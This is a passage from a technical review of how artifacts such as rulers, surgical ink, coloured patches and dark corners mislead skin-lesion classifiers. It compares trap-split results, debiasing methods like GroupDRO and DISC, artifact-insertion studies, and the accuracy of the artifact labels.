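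$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta}-0.3\sum_{k=1}^{7}\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The derivatives, or gradients, give the direction in which each error grows, so subtracting a gradient reduces that error. The minus sign inside the brackets reverses this for the artifact classifiers' errors, so the extractor moves towards features that make artifacts harder to detect. The factor of 0.3 reduces each artifact classifier's effect on the step.

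The table compares the results with those of standard training on the 2020 trap splits.

| Network and training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, standard | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet18, Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| ResNet152, Learning Not to Learn | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |
| Inception-v4, standard | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |

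Only ResNet18 is reported both with and without the method, so it gives the only fair comparison. Its gain was largest on the trap test (0.067), smaller on the dermoscopic Atlas images (0.038) and smallest on the clinical Atlas images (0.024). Bissoto and colleagues write that the largest gain came on the clinical Atlas images, and in their conclusion they count it as the only improvement. That is true if one compares ResNet152 with Inception-v4, which are different networks.

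Even so, 0.514 is about chance. The same network had reached 0.624 when the researchers simply replaced every background with an average one.

One likely reason for the weak result is that a trap split ties the artifacts so closely to the diagnosis that it is hard to remove information about one without losing information about the other. In the training part of Trap Set 1, 81% of malignant images and 31% of benign ones have a ruler. Even if the extractor passed on only a perfect diagnosis, the ruler classifier could detect rulers with an AUC of about 0.67 by predicting one in every malignant image. The reversed gradients therefore also work against features that help recognise melanoma.

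The artifact classifiers may also have been too simple. Each was a single linear layer, while the diagnostic classifier contained half of the ResNet's main blocks and could have recovered artifact information that a linear layer misses. But Bissoto and colleagues also tried making the artifact classifiers deeper and attaching them later in the network, and neither change helped.

### GroupDRO

Two years later, the group had more success with group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO). Standard training minimises the average error over all images. GroupDRO divides the training images into environments and minimises the error in whichever environment is doing worst:

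$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{e}\ \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i\in e}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The sum runs over the $n_e$ images in environment *e*. Bissoto and colleagues put images in the same environment if they had the same combination of artifacts and the same diagnosis. For example, malignant lesions whose only artifacts are a ruler and dark corners form one environment, and benign lesions with the same two artifacts form another. Seven artifacts allow 128 combinations, so with two diagnoses there are 256 possible environments. Only about 90 contained images, and training used those.

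The ruler counts from Trap Set 1 show why this discourages shortcuts. Suppose a classifier cannot see the lesion at all. It can give every image the overall malignancy rate of 20%, or it can use the ruler and give 40% to images with one and 6% to images without. The errors, calculated as in standard training, are:

| Environment | Images | Error, 20% for every image | Error, using the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
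| Malignant, ruler | 295 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 70 | 1.61 | 2.74 |
| Benign, ruler | 446 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Benign, no ruler | 1,011 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Average over all images | 1,822 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Standard training encourages a classifier to use the ruler because doing so lowers the average error from 0.50 to 0.42. GroupDRO instead minimizes the largest error in any environment, and using the ruler raises that from 1.61 to 2.74 because the classifier is now confidently wrong about the 70 melanomas without one. Without seeing the lesion, a classifier can do no better under GroupDRO than give every image a 50% probability of malignancy, for an error of 0.69 in all four environments. To get below 0.69 in every environment, it has to separate malignant from benign lesions both among images with a ruler and among images without one, and the ruler can't help with either.

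This works only if the environments separate the diagnoses. If they only separated images with a ruler from images without one, the ruler-based classifier would have a worst error of 0.67, and no other classifier that ignored the lesion could do better. GroupDRO would then not steer the model away from using the ruler.

Training across environments also needs counterexamples. If every training image with some artifact is benign, no environment exists in which relying on that artifact causes errors. The real data used in *Out of Spuriousity*, a 2024 method paper, had no malignant lesions with patches, so the paper had to create artificial images of them to use GroupDRO as a comparison.

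Small environments are another difficulty, because a network can memorise a handful of images without learning anything general. The 12,360 training images average fewer than 140 per environment, and some environments are far smaller. GroupDRO counters this problem with stronger limits on the size of the network's weights, early stopping, and a setting that encourages the network to fit small environments.

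### Scores on the hardest trap test

Bissoto and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 2019 trap splits with each method. The AUCs below are for a bias factor of 1. The AUC for standard training with NoiseCrop comes from the 2023 slides.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.58 |
| Representation Self-Challenging | 0.59 |
| GroupDRO | 0.68 |
| Standard training, NoiseCrop at test time | 0.73 |
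| GroupDRO, NoiseCrop at test time | 0.74 |
| GroupDRO tuned on test information | 0.77 |

Representation Self-Challenging needs no artifact labels. At every training step it finds the features that contribute most to the current prediction, sets them to zero and makes the network learn from the rest. The idea is that shortcuts are easy to learn and so tend to be among the strongest features.

The method made almost no difference here, plausibly for two reasons. First, when several artifacts all point to the same diagnosis, a network that loses the ruler for one step can use the dark corners instead. Second, the method pushes a network to learn additional features, which these networks may not need. The NoiseCrop results had shown that ordinary networks already learn useful lesion features on a trap split, but that the artifacts outweigh those features at test time.

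GroupDRO improved the score by 0.10 on the original test images but by only about 0.01 once NoiseCrop had removed the background. It seems mainly to have reduced the weight the network gave to artifacts. The 2022 paper instead credits GroupDRO with learning more robust features, which NoiseCrop then allows the network to use. But if GroupDRO had taught the network much more about lesions, the improvement should still be visible when little except the lesion is left in the image.

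The 0.77 shows how much GroupDRO's performance depends on the choice of settings, such as the size of each training step. The creators of GroupDRO recommend choosing them on validation images in which the artifacts are evenly balanced. Bissoto and colleagues considered this unrealistic because nobody can know in advance what a perfectly balanced set would look like. They instead used validation images drawn at random from the training side, then chose the settings again using information from the test to see how well the method could do at best. They thought the many small environments made GroupDRO less sensitive to this choice than it usually is. But the better settings raised the score by 0.09, nearly as much as GroupDRO itself did.

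The paper's table also lists 0.54 for Learning Not to Learn, but according to a footnote, that figure comes from a ResNet152 on the 2018 images. It doesn't show that the method is worse than standard training, which scored 0.58, because the 2018 splits reverse the link between rulers and diagnosis about twice as strongly.

At low bias factors, GroupDRO scored below standard training. Bissoto and colleagues argue that this harm may be illusory, because artifacts still help on those tests and a model that doesn't use them loses that advantage. This probably explains part of the lower score on a random split. But GroupDRO also lets a few images in rare environments dominate training, which could make any network worse at diagnosis, and a lower score on a random split could come from either cause.

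### The labels are also the answer key

GroupDRO had an important advantage over standard training and Representation Self-Challenging in this comparison because only GroupDRO used the artifact labels during training. It formed its environments from the same labels that the solver used to decide which links to reverse in the test, so the labels identified exactly which clues would become misleading.

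A good score on a trap split shows that a network can learn to ignore labelled artifacts, but not whether it ignores unlabelled clues. A network could even stop relying on rulers and instead use an unlabelled quirk of a clinic's camera, which would improve its score if the quirk went with the same diagnosis in both the training and test images. In their 2022 slides, Bissoto and colleagues claim only robustness against known biases.

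Hiding some of the labels from GroupDRO while keeping those artifacts in the trap would test whether it depends on having the right labels. *Discover and Cure* did something close to this, though it didn't present it as a test of GroupDRO. It labelled only the presence of hair for every method that needed groups, and GroupDRO scored 0.364 on the 2018 trap splits, the same as standard training. This is consistent with GroupDRO needing the right labels, and it doesn't contradict the 0.68 obtained with labels for all seven artifacts. However, the two experiments also differ in their images and training details.

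Later work found that a model can improve somewhat without the labels. *EPVT* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a vision transformer and five groups of training images: dark corners, hair, gel bubbles, rulers and clean. It adds a prompt for each group, a set of learnable numbers that the transformer processes together with the image. The prompts share a common part, so what the network learns from one group can help with the others. A small extra network computes how to mix the prompts for a new image. Because artifacts often occur together, training also blends pairs of images from different groups.

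At a bias factor of 1, this method scored 0.094 above standard training, a gain close to GroupDRO's. *Prompt-driven Latent Domain Generalization for Medical Image Classification*, a later paper by the same researchers, removed the need for artifact labels. It formed the groups by clustering features from an early layer of the network, where differences in style are more visible than those in diagnosis. The clusters matched the artifact labels only loosely, but when the researchers plotted them, they recognised ink, dark corners, dark skin and light skin. This version scored 0.061 above standard training, about two thirds of the gain with labels.

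Both versions did worse than standard training at bias factors of 0 and 0.3. Yan and colleagues, like the Campinas group, attribute this to the help that standard training gets from artifacts. That explanation is reasonable at 0 but less convincing at 0.3, where rulers, dark corners and hair are almost unrelated to the diagnosis in the test images. Patches still help, but they are rare. Some of the drop at 0.3 may therefore be a real loss of diagnostic ability.

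### DISC and its bank of concepts

DISC, the method introduced in *Discover and Cure*, is designed to find shortcuts automatically. It uses a bank of 224 visual concepts, such as "stripes" or "redness", each with 200 pictures made by an image generator. For skin lesions, the researchers used only the colours and textures, because objects such as sofas and trees were irrelevant.

DISC first trains an ordinary network and uses its features and predictions to sort the images of each diagnosis into three clusters. It combines these at random into three environments, each containing both diagnoses. For every concept, it also finds the direction $v_i$ in the network's features that best separates pictures of the concept from other pictures. It then calculates

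$$S_i=\operatorname{Var}_j\,(v_i\cdot M_j)$$

where $M_j$ describes how the images of environment *j* alone would change the final layer for the diagnosis that goes with the concept. A large value of $S_i$ means that the concept is useful for the diagnosis in some environments and much less so in others, which DISC takes as a sign of a spurious correlation.

DISC makes such concepts common in images of both diagnoses. If stripes are associated with melanoma, it blends pictures of stripes into benign training images and keeps their benign labels. It repeats the calculation after every pass through the data, because suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another.

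The experiment used a ResNet-50 on the 2018 trap splits and averaged the AUC over the splits:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| V-REx | 0.245 |
| Standard training | 0.364 |
| GroupDRO, hair labels only | 0.364 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.455 |
| DISC with fixed concept scores | 0.471 |
| DISC with random concepts | 0.493 |
| DISC | 0.551 |

Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict the diagnosis equally well in every environment, was the best of the existing methods, but DISC beat its AUC by 0.096. V-REx, which tries to make the error equal across environments, had an AUC of 0.245, where random ranking would give 0.5. Invariant risk minimisation and V-REx were given only the hair labels.

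Blending in randomly chosen colours and textures raised the score from 0.364 to 0.493, so about two thirds of DISC's gain does not depend on finding the right concepts. Choosing the concepts by their scores added another 0.058, bringing the total to 0.551. At that level, the network still ranked lesions only slightly better than chance on this test.

*Discover and Cure* lists 1,826 images for training, 154 for validation and 618 for testing. The validation and test images total 772, the size of the test part of Trap Set 1, so the validation images may have come from the reversed side. If they did, the methods in this table had the same kind of help with their settings as the version of GroupDRO that reached 0.77.

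### Outside test sets

A network that has stopped using artifacts and learned more about lesions should do better on images from other collections. Bissoto and colleagues tested their networks on four outside test sets. GroupDRO alone helped only on PH2 and, when training bias was high, on the clinical Atlas images. GroupDRO combined with NoiseCrop helped consistently only on PAD-UFES-20.

The researchers looked at the artifacts in each collection to explain the pattern. PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink, both similar to those in the 2019 training images. The Atlas rarely shows dark corners and has a different style of ruler. All four sets contain hair, and none contains patches or gel borders. The collections that gained most were the ones that shared artifacts with the training images. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to avoid the known artifacts but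 not to rely on clinically relevant features. In a 2024 talk, Bissoto still said that robustness to artifacts "did not lead to more robust representation in general".

The conclusion is plausible, and the tiny gain from GroupDRO after NoiseCrop supports it. The shared-artifact explanation is weaker because the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, it rests on four collections (one of which, PH2, has only 200 images), and it does not fit the gain on the clinical Atlas images well.

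The methods may also have had little room to improve scores on these collections. Models given standard training scored about the same as the training bias rose, apart from a slight fall on PH2 and a slight rise on PAD-UFES-20. If amplifying the artifacts in training does so little harm on an outside set, removing their influence can't improve scores there much.

Other experiments found a different pattern. These AUCs are from *Prompt-driven Latent Domain Generalization for Medical Image Classification*, which trained the same type of vision transformer with every method:

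| Method | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical | PAD-UFES-20 | PH2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.802 | 0.720 | 0.757 | 0.846 |
| GroupDRO, five artifact groups | 0.826 | 0.729 | 0.800 | 0.850 |
| Prompts, artifact labels | 0.833 | 0.745 | 0.874 | 0.925 |
| Prompts, no artifact labels | 0.837 | 0.720 | 0.899 | 0.891 |

Here GroupDRO helps on the dermoscopic Atlas images and barely helps on PH2. The Campinas group found the reverse, with a gain on PH2 and none on Atlas. The method is not quite the same, though, because the groups used here do not separate the diagnoses. The baseline is also unstable. Standard training scores 0.757 on PAD-UFES-20 here, but Yan and colleagues had reported 0.826 a year earlier. With the older figures, GroupDRO slightly lowers the score on that set.

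The prompts brought larger gains, up to 0.14 on PAD-UFES-20, so training on groups of images can help with unfamiliar collections. These gains don't necessarily mean that the network stopped using artifacts. The method adapts the network to each kind of image, and the version without labels formed some of its groups by skin colour. It may help mostly with differences in camera, lighting and skin rather than with rulers or ink.

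### Work from 2025 and 2026

No training method published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have a reported score on the trap splits. The most recent paper to use them is *SwordBench*, from May 2026, and it studies a way of correcting a network after training. It takes the features *h* that a large pre-trained model produces for an image, finds the direction *v* that best indicates an artifact, and removes that component:

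$$\bar h=h-(v^{\top}h)\,v$$

On the skin images, *SwordBench* measures how well each direction detects its artifact and whether removing that direction harms the diagnosis of images without the artifact. Its test of whether removal corrects biased predictions uses only artificial data, where the same picture exists with and without the unwanted feature. The results therefore do not show how much removing a direction would raise a classifier's score on a trap split.

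Newer training methods use other tests built from ISIC images. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) follows the protocol of an earlier method, GEORGE. *SpurCon* (2026) uses the 2020 ISIC set and reports accuracy on the group of images each method classifies worst. An existing method had a higher average accuracy than *SpurCon* but got every image in its worst group wrong. This is weaker evidence of artifact use than a low AUC on a trap split, because a classifier that ignored artifacts and called every lesion benign would also score zero on any malignant group.

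Trap splits cannot reverse the link between patches and benign lesions, so it is useful that patches have also been studied separately. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a system that generated concepts such as "orange circular marker" on its own. The researchers used labels to identify the concepts that matched patches, removed the training images that showed those concepts, and retrained the final classifier. They then inserted patches into images of malignant lesions that the classifier had recognised correctly. The patch led to a wrong diagnosis in 74.9% of these images before the filtering and 59.9% after it.

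## Do artifacts mislead models when their link to the diagnosis is not amplified?

Some artifacts mislead classifiers trained on ordinary image collections. The evidence is good for surgical ink, certain rulers, coloured patches and very large dark corners. It is weaker for hair, and no insertion study seems to have covered gel bubbles or gel borders.

The sharp drop in performance on trap splits cannot answer this question, because researchers had strengthened the link between artifacts and diagnosis in the training images. A more direct test is to compare a trained classifier's scores for the same lesion with and without an artifact. Any change in the score must then come from the artifact or from the way it was added.

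### Ink on the same lesion

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, ran this test on a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. Its makers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. The researchers photographed 107 nevi and 23 melanomas with and without marks from a gentian violet surgical pen, then cropped the marked pictures by hand to remove the ink. Converted from percentages to whole lesions, the results were:

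| Images | Melanomas recognised | Nevi called melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms, yet the AUC fell by less than 0.05. This could happen if ink raises every lesion's score by a similar amount: the ranking would barely change, but many nevi would cross the fixed cut-off above which the device reports melanoma.

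The AUC would fall further if every nevus and no melanoma had ink. As a rough estimate, suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The rise in false alarms then implies that ink raised the nevus scores by about 1.1 standard deviations, which would lower the AUC from 0.969 to about 0.86. That is a serious loss, but ordinary networks score 0.58 or less on a full trap test, so this classifier did not depend on ink for most of its ability.

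Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common beside melanomas in the training images, which is plausible but unproven. In the hand-labelled 2018 ISIC set, ink is slightly more common beside benign lesions, so a network trained on those images could learn to associate ink with benign lesions instead. The experiment shows that ink misled one commercial product, but ISIC-trained networks may not err in the same direction.

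The cropped images had fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. Something else in the surroundings may have been misleading the classifier, or the classifier may do better when the lesion fills more of the frame.

### Rulers and dark corners

Rulers can mislead a classifier even more than ink, depending on their design. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. It correctly called 87.9% of the nevi benign when the images had no scale bar. Four of the bars reduced this to between 0% and 43.9%.

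Only two of the six bars significantly lowered the AUC, to 0.848 and 0.520. With the other four, a clinic that put the same bar in every picture could in principle correct the problem by raising the cut-off. With an AUC of 0.520, no cut-off would help, because the classifier could hardly tell melanomas from nevi.

The yes/no labels treat all these designs alike, although one bar makes little difference to the classifier and another ruins its diagnosis.

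It is less clear that the classifier had learned to associate rulers with melanoma. A bar unlike anything in the training images could also push a network towards "melanoma". To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often each design appeared in training, and with which diagnoses.

Dark corners had a smaller effect. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021), in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, added small, medium or large dark corners to pictures of 173 benign and 60 malignant lesions. Moleanalyzer-pro performed about as well with small and medium corners as with none. With large corners, false alarms rose from about 6 to 21 of the 173 benign lesions, and correctly recognised malignant lesions rose from 54 to 58 of 60. The AUC barely changed, from 0.961 to 0.962.

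This effect does not show up in the AUC. The problem also seems limited to large dark corners, whereas the Campinas labels count any visible dark corner.

### Networks trained on public images

The commercial products are useful test cases because companies sell them to doctors, but their training images are not public. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried to remove the biases that Winkler and colleagues had found, but could not train a network on the same data. Instead, they skewed a set of ISIC images until their own network showed a similar bias.

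For the ink experiment in *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022), they removed all benign training images with ink. They also duplicated each malignant image with ink 20 times, altering the copies at random. They did the same for rulers with 18 duplicates, then tested the networks on the lesions from the 2019 ink study, with pasted rulers in the second test. Standard training gave these AUCs:

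| Training images skewed for | Lesions without the artifact | Same lesions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| Rulers | 0.999 | 0.831 |

The training images behind these drops had amplified links, much as in a trap split, so the drops are not results at natural strength. The test still shows that a network trained this way recognises these melanomas almost perfectly once the artifact is gone. Learning Not to Learn also worked better here than on the trap splits, raising the AUC on inked lesions to 0.957. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suspect that the seven artifact classifiers in the 2020 experiment may have interfered with one another.

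They also trained networks on the unskewed images. A method that discouraged one network from detecting rulers changed its AUC by less than 0.01 on both kinds of Atlas images and on a set of clinical photographs called Asan. On the two sets of 100 images that Brinker and colleagues had given to dermatologists, the AUC rose from 0.853 to 0.886 and from 0.744 to 0.882. The second gain is large, but each set has only 20 malignant lesions, and this was one of the best results from many combinations. Rulers do not seem to have hurt this network's performance much.

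### Pasting artifacts into ordinary test images

The best test at natural strength on public data comes from *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Limeros trained a network on 30,118 images from the 2019 and 2020 ISIC sets without changing how often artifacts occurred. They then pasted 25 artifacts, one at a time, into each of 7,530 test images and counted how often the diagnosis switched. The table averages over five versions of each artifact:

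| Artifact added | Diagnoses switched | Malignant to benign | Benign to malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 129 (1.7%) | 24 | 104 |
| Dense hair | 109 (1.4%) | 90 | 19 |
| Ruler | 81 (1.1%) | 76 | 5 |
| Short hair | 77 (1.0%) | 67 | 10 |

Ordinary hair switched only 27 diagnoses. "Frame" covers black borders as well as the darkening that the Campinas group labels as dark corners.

Most predictions therefore stayed the same, but the effect varied widely between versions of an artifact. Rulers switched 81 diagnoses on average, but the median was 29, so one or two designs must have caused most of the errors. Diagnoses of malignant lesions were also much more likely to switch. A ruler changed about 7.5% of the malignant results to benign, and dense hair changed about 8.8%, which in a clinic would mean missed cancers.

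Among 2,000 of the real images that were labelled, half of them malignant, frames appeared in 25% of the malignant images and 6% of the benign ones. This difference helps to explain why large frames usually switched diagnoses from benign to malignant, as a network that had learned to associate frames with malignancy would be expected to do. The result agrees with the effect of large dark corners on Moleanalyzer-pro.

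Rulers were more common in malignant images (29%) than in benign ones (21%), yet adding one mostly made the network classify malignant lesions as benign. Short hair had the same effect, although it was about equally common in both classes. A spurious correlation with the diagnosis does not explain either result. Perhaps the pasted objects hid parts of the lesion that the network needed, or the particular rulers resembled ones found beside benign lesions.

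Dense hair was about twice as common in benign images, so the network may have switched its diagnoses to "benign" because it had learned to associate hair with benign lesions. It could also have switched because the hair covered the signs of melanoma. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hair can disturb a diagnosis, but weak evidence that the network used hair as a clue.

The other 4,000 labelled images came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images resembling those they were trained on. The generated images had fewer rulers and less hair than the real ones, but more frames, especially in the malignant class. Adding 15,000 generated malignant images to the training set reduced the number of diagnoses switched by frames from 129 to 59 when the GAN was trained only on malignant lesions, but raised it to 223 when one GAN was trained on both classes.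 Counting artifacts in the training images was therefore not enough to predict how strongly the network would react to them.

Not every failure on unedited images comes from artifacts. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, found that the top 25 entries in the 2019 ISIC challenge classified 47.1% of images from disease categories absent from the training data as malignant. This error rate concerns unfamiliar diseases and can't by itself show whether rulers or ink mislead models. Comparing error rates on images with and without rulers would be more relevant, but it would still mix the effect of the ruler with differences in lesions and clinics.

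### Patches

Coloured patches differ from the other artifacts because their link to the diagnosis can be almost perfect even when no researcher has amplified it. Many of the ISIC images with patches come from SONIC, a collection of benign lesions within the Archive. Training data that include these images can therefore contain thousands of benign lesions with patches and practically no malignant ones.

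This makes the 74.9% error rate that *S²COPE* reports for inserted patches relevant even when the link between patches and diagnosis is not amplified. The rate is about ten times that for the rulers pasted by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, although the classifiers were very different. *S²COPE* used a linear classifier whose only inputs were scores for how well an image matched a list of verbal descriptions. Some of those descriptions were of coloured stickers, so the classifier could detect patches particularly easily.

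Filtering the training images may have helped only partly because the filter missed many patches. It flagged 6,463 images, 95.5% of them correctly, and found 83.4% of the images with patches. By those figures, roughly 1,200 images with patches remained in the training set. The inserted patch may also have disturbed the match between the image and descriptions of the lesion. Inserting a neutral object of the same size would have tested this, but the experiment had no such control.

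A network can also treat the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) put an artificial patch in every benign training image and in no malignant one. They then used a training method that discourages a network from using the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The resulting network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% with one, because adding a patch removed the absence it had learned to rely on. When they also discouraged the network from using the patch's absence, it recognised 43% of malignant lesions with a patch.

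The link in that experiment was perfect, so the size of the effect does not apply to real ISIC data. In Rieger and colleagues' images, only about half of the benign lesions had a patch, which makes a missing patch a much weaker sign of malignancy. But it is still a clue in every image without a patch, including every image from a clinic that never uses them.

### How strong does the link have to be?

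In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) measured how a network's reliance on an artifact grows with the artifact's link to melanoma. They removed the 2019 ISIC images that already showed the dark rim of a microscope lens. They then added an artificial rim to between 10% and 90% of the melanoma images, and to no others, and trained a network for each percentage. To see how much the rim helped, they compared each network's balanced accuracy on test images with and without the added rims.

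Only the melanoma images differ between those two tests, so the whole difference comes from how many melanomas the network recognises. With eight diagnoses in the average, each point of balanced accuracy stands for eight points of melanoma recognition. That gives:

| Melanoma images with the rim | Gain in balanced accuracy | Gain in melanomas recognised | Gain among images with the rim |
|---|---|---|---|
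| 10% | 0.2 points | about 2 points | about 16% |
| 40% | 1.3 points | about 10 points | about 26% |
| 90% | 7.0 points | about 56 points | about 62% |

The effect looks small in the original figures because they average it over diagnoses that never had the rim. Among images with the rim, it made a noticeable difference even at the weakest setting. At that setting, the rim's correlation with melanoma in the test images was 0.30, which is stronger than the natural correlations in the same data. The strongest that Rane and colleagues mention are 0.22 between red colour and nevi and 0.18 between rulers and melanoma.

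These tests measure how much an artifact helps when it suggests the correct diagnosis. None of the nevi had a rim, so the tests do not show how often the rim would make the network mistake a nevus for melanoma.

The experiment was meant mainly to test ICON, which estimates how much of a network's internal activity each artifact explains. ICON analyses all labelled artifacts and diagnoses together, so that an artifact scores low if it merely accompanies something else. For a network trained on images without the rim, ICON assigned the rim less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, however strongly the rim was correlated with melanoma in the test images. A common alternative, which tests whether a simple classifier can detect the artifact from the network's features, assigned it up to 12%. This supports the distinction between detecting an artifact and using it.

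ICON does not establish how much networks use natural artifacts. Rane and colleagues included seven natural artifacts but checked the method by changing only artificial ones. ICON also left about half of the variation in the final layer of these networks unexplained. Other clues, or signs of disease more specific than the diagnosis labels, could account for much of that variation.

The coloured squares in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* had a visible effect even when their link to the diagnosis was much weaker. But every image had a square, and its colour could mislead the network. The rim was missing from most training images, and removing it only took away a helpful clue. Both results fit the idea that a weak link can matter when a clue is easy to see and present in almost every image.

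### Insertion tests and trap splits

An insertion test shows how one finished model reacts to one artifact. It holds the lesion constant, which a trap split cannot do, and it works even on a commercial product whose training data are secret. A trap split requires training a new model, but it shows what kind of model a training method produces when misleading clues are strong.

Trap splits have the advantage of using real artifacts in untouched photographs. A pasted object can have unnatural edges or cover something important, and a network may react to those flaws instead of the artifact. Winkler and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by drawing marks on real skin. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei report that the 2021 ruler study found no significant difference between pasted rulers and real ones, but such checks are still uncommon.

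Adding a random object to an image is a useful control when testing the effect of an artifact. In an experiment on everyday photographs, Hesse and colleagues measured how strongly individual features of a network responded before and after they pasted in a small patch. For one network, a random patch lowered the average response from 2.98 to 2.68, while a patch chosen to suppress the feature lowered it to 0.94, so most of the second drop must have come from what the patch showed. The same comparison with rulers or stickers on skin images would help distinguish a learned shortcut from the effect of adding any object to the image.

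Tests that add artifacts one at a time miss the effect of combinations, such as a ruler, ink and dark corners all associated with melanoma. A trap split includes such combinations, but it cannot show which artifact caused an error, or whether a difference in clinics or patients caused it instead.

Only an insertion test gives figures for roughly estimating a clinic's false-alarm rate. In the 2019 ink study, the classifier raised a false alarm for 16% of unmarked nevi and 54% of marked ones. If 18% of a clinic's nevi had ink, as in the benign images of the 2018 ISIC set, the overall rate would be 0.82 × 16% + 0.18 × 54%, or about 23%. This assumes that the clinic's nevi and pen marks resemble those in the study.

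## How far can the labels and the released splits be trusted?

The hand labels for the 2018 images seem accurate for rulers, ink and patches, but more doubtful for gel bubbles. The inferred labels for the 2019 images contain many more errors, which make the trap weaker, though it still works. The released splits can show that a classifier relies on misleading clues, but not which ones, because the splits are too small and reverse too many clues at once.

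### How accurate are the hand labels?

Bissoto and colleagues never reported how often two labellers agreed, and no later paper seems to have done so. Their artifact detectors offer an indirect check, because a detector cannot predict random labelling mistakes. About half of the images contain a ruler, so if a random share *e* of the ruler labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would have an AUC of only 1 − *e* when judged against them. The real detector reached 0.982, so random mistakes can affect at most about 2% of the ruler labels. The limit is lower still for ink and patches, because they are rarer and a few false labels would lower the AUC more.

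The detector scored 0.853 on gel bubbles, so up to 15% of the bubble labels could be wrong. The score could also be low because bubbles are hard for a network to detect.

This check misses consistent mistakes. If a labeller always overlooked lone graduation marks at the edge of the picture, the detector would learn to overlook them too and still score well.

Even correct labels can overstate a reversal, because they don't record an artifact's size. Only large dark corners misled the classifier in the insertion study, so part of the labelled reversal may not affect a network.

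### What errors in the inferred labels do

For the 2019 images, Bissoto and colleagues sorted by labels that networks had inferred, so the published correlations describe those labels and not the artifacts themselves. Let *p* be the share of images labelled "ruler" that really have one, and *q* the share labelled "no ruler" that really have none. If the errors have nothing to do with the diagnosis, the real gap in ruler frequency between malignant and benign images is

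$$g_{\text{real}}=(p+q-1)\,g_{\text{label}}$$

If roughly 7% of the ruler labels are wrong and a fifth of the images contain a ruler, *p* is about 0.77 and *q* about 0.98, so the real gap is three quarters of the labelled one. For gel bubbles, with 23% of the labels wrong, the real gap is only about half the labelled one. The reversal in the 2019 splits is therefore milder than the correlations suggest.

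Labelling errors are more harmful when they correlate with the hospital an image came from. If the ruler detector partly responds to one hospital's lighting, the program that builds the splits will assign that hospital's images to the training and test sets as if they all had rulers. A classifier's drop in performance on the trap test could then come from the lighting rather than the rulers.

GroupDRO forms its environments from all seven labels at once, so a single wrong label puts an image in the wrong environment. By the same rough method, and assuming independent errors, only about 40% of the images would have all seven labels right. Some of the 90 or so environments contain very few images, and one of those might contain only mislabelled images. GroupDRO would still give that environment a great deal of weight if the classifier's error on it were high.

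The ruler counts from Trap Set 1 suggest why the method could work despite labelling errors. Malignant images without a ruler do most to discourage a classifier from relying on rulers. If 7% of the ruler labels were wrong, the environment meant for these images would contain 65 correctly placed images and about 21 that do have a ruler. The average loss there for a classifier that relied on rulers would fall from 2.74 to 2.30. That is still well above the 1.61 for a classifier that gives every image a 20% probability of malignancy, so GroupDRO would still penalise the shortcut, though less strongly.

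Part of the gain may have a less favourable explanation, because the trap test relies on the same inferred labels. If a detector responds to a hospital's lighting, GroupDRO trains the network to ignore the lighting, which raises its score on the test. The gain of 0.10 shows that the network relies less on whatever the detectors picked up, which may include more than artifacts.

### How many rulers are there in the 2019 set?

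Three groups have labelled rulers in the 2019 set, and their counts differ widely. Rane and colleagues list 260 images with rulers, using labels from *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025). *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* reports 3,445. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues labelled a smaller pool of 19,000 images and found rulers in 20.3% of them, or more than 3,800.

| Labels | Images in the pool | Rulers | Dark corners or lens frame |
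|---|---|---|---|
| Pahde and colleagues | 25,331 | 260 (1.0%) | 795 (3.1%) |
| *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* | 25,331 | 3,445 (13.6%) | 9,187 (36.3%) |
| Gómez-Martínez and colleagues | 19,000 | about 3,860 (20.3%) | about 6,210 (32.7%) |

The first two cover the same images, so a difference in the pool cannot explain the gap between 260 and 3,445. The main reason is probably the method. Pahde and colleagues designed theirs to save people from looking at every image. It starts with a few known examples of an artifact and finds the direction *h* in a network's internal features that marks it. Every other image *x*, with features *a*(*x*), then gets the score

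$$s(x)=h^{\top}a(x)$$

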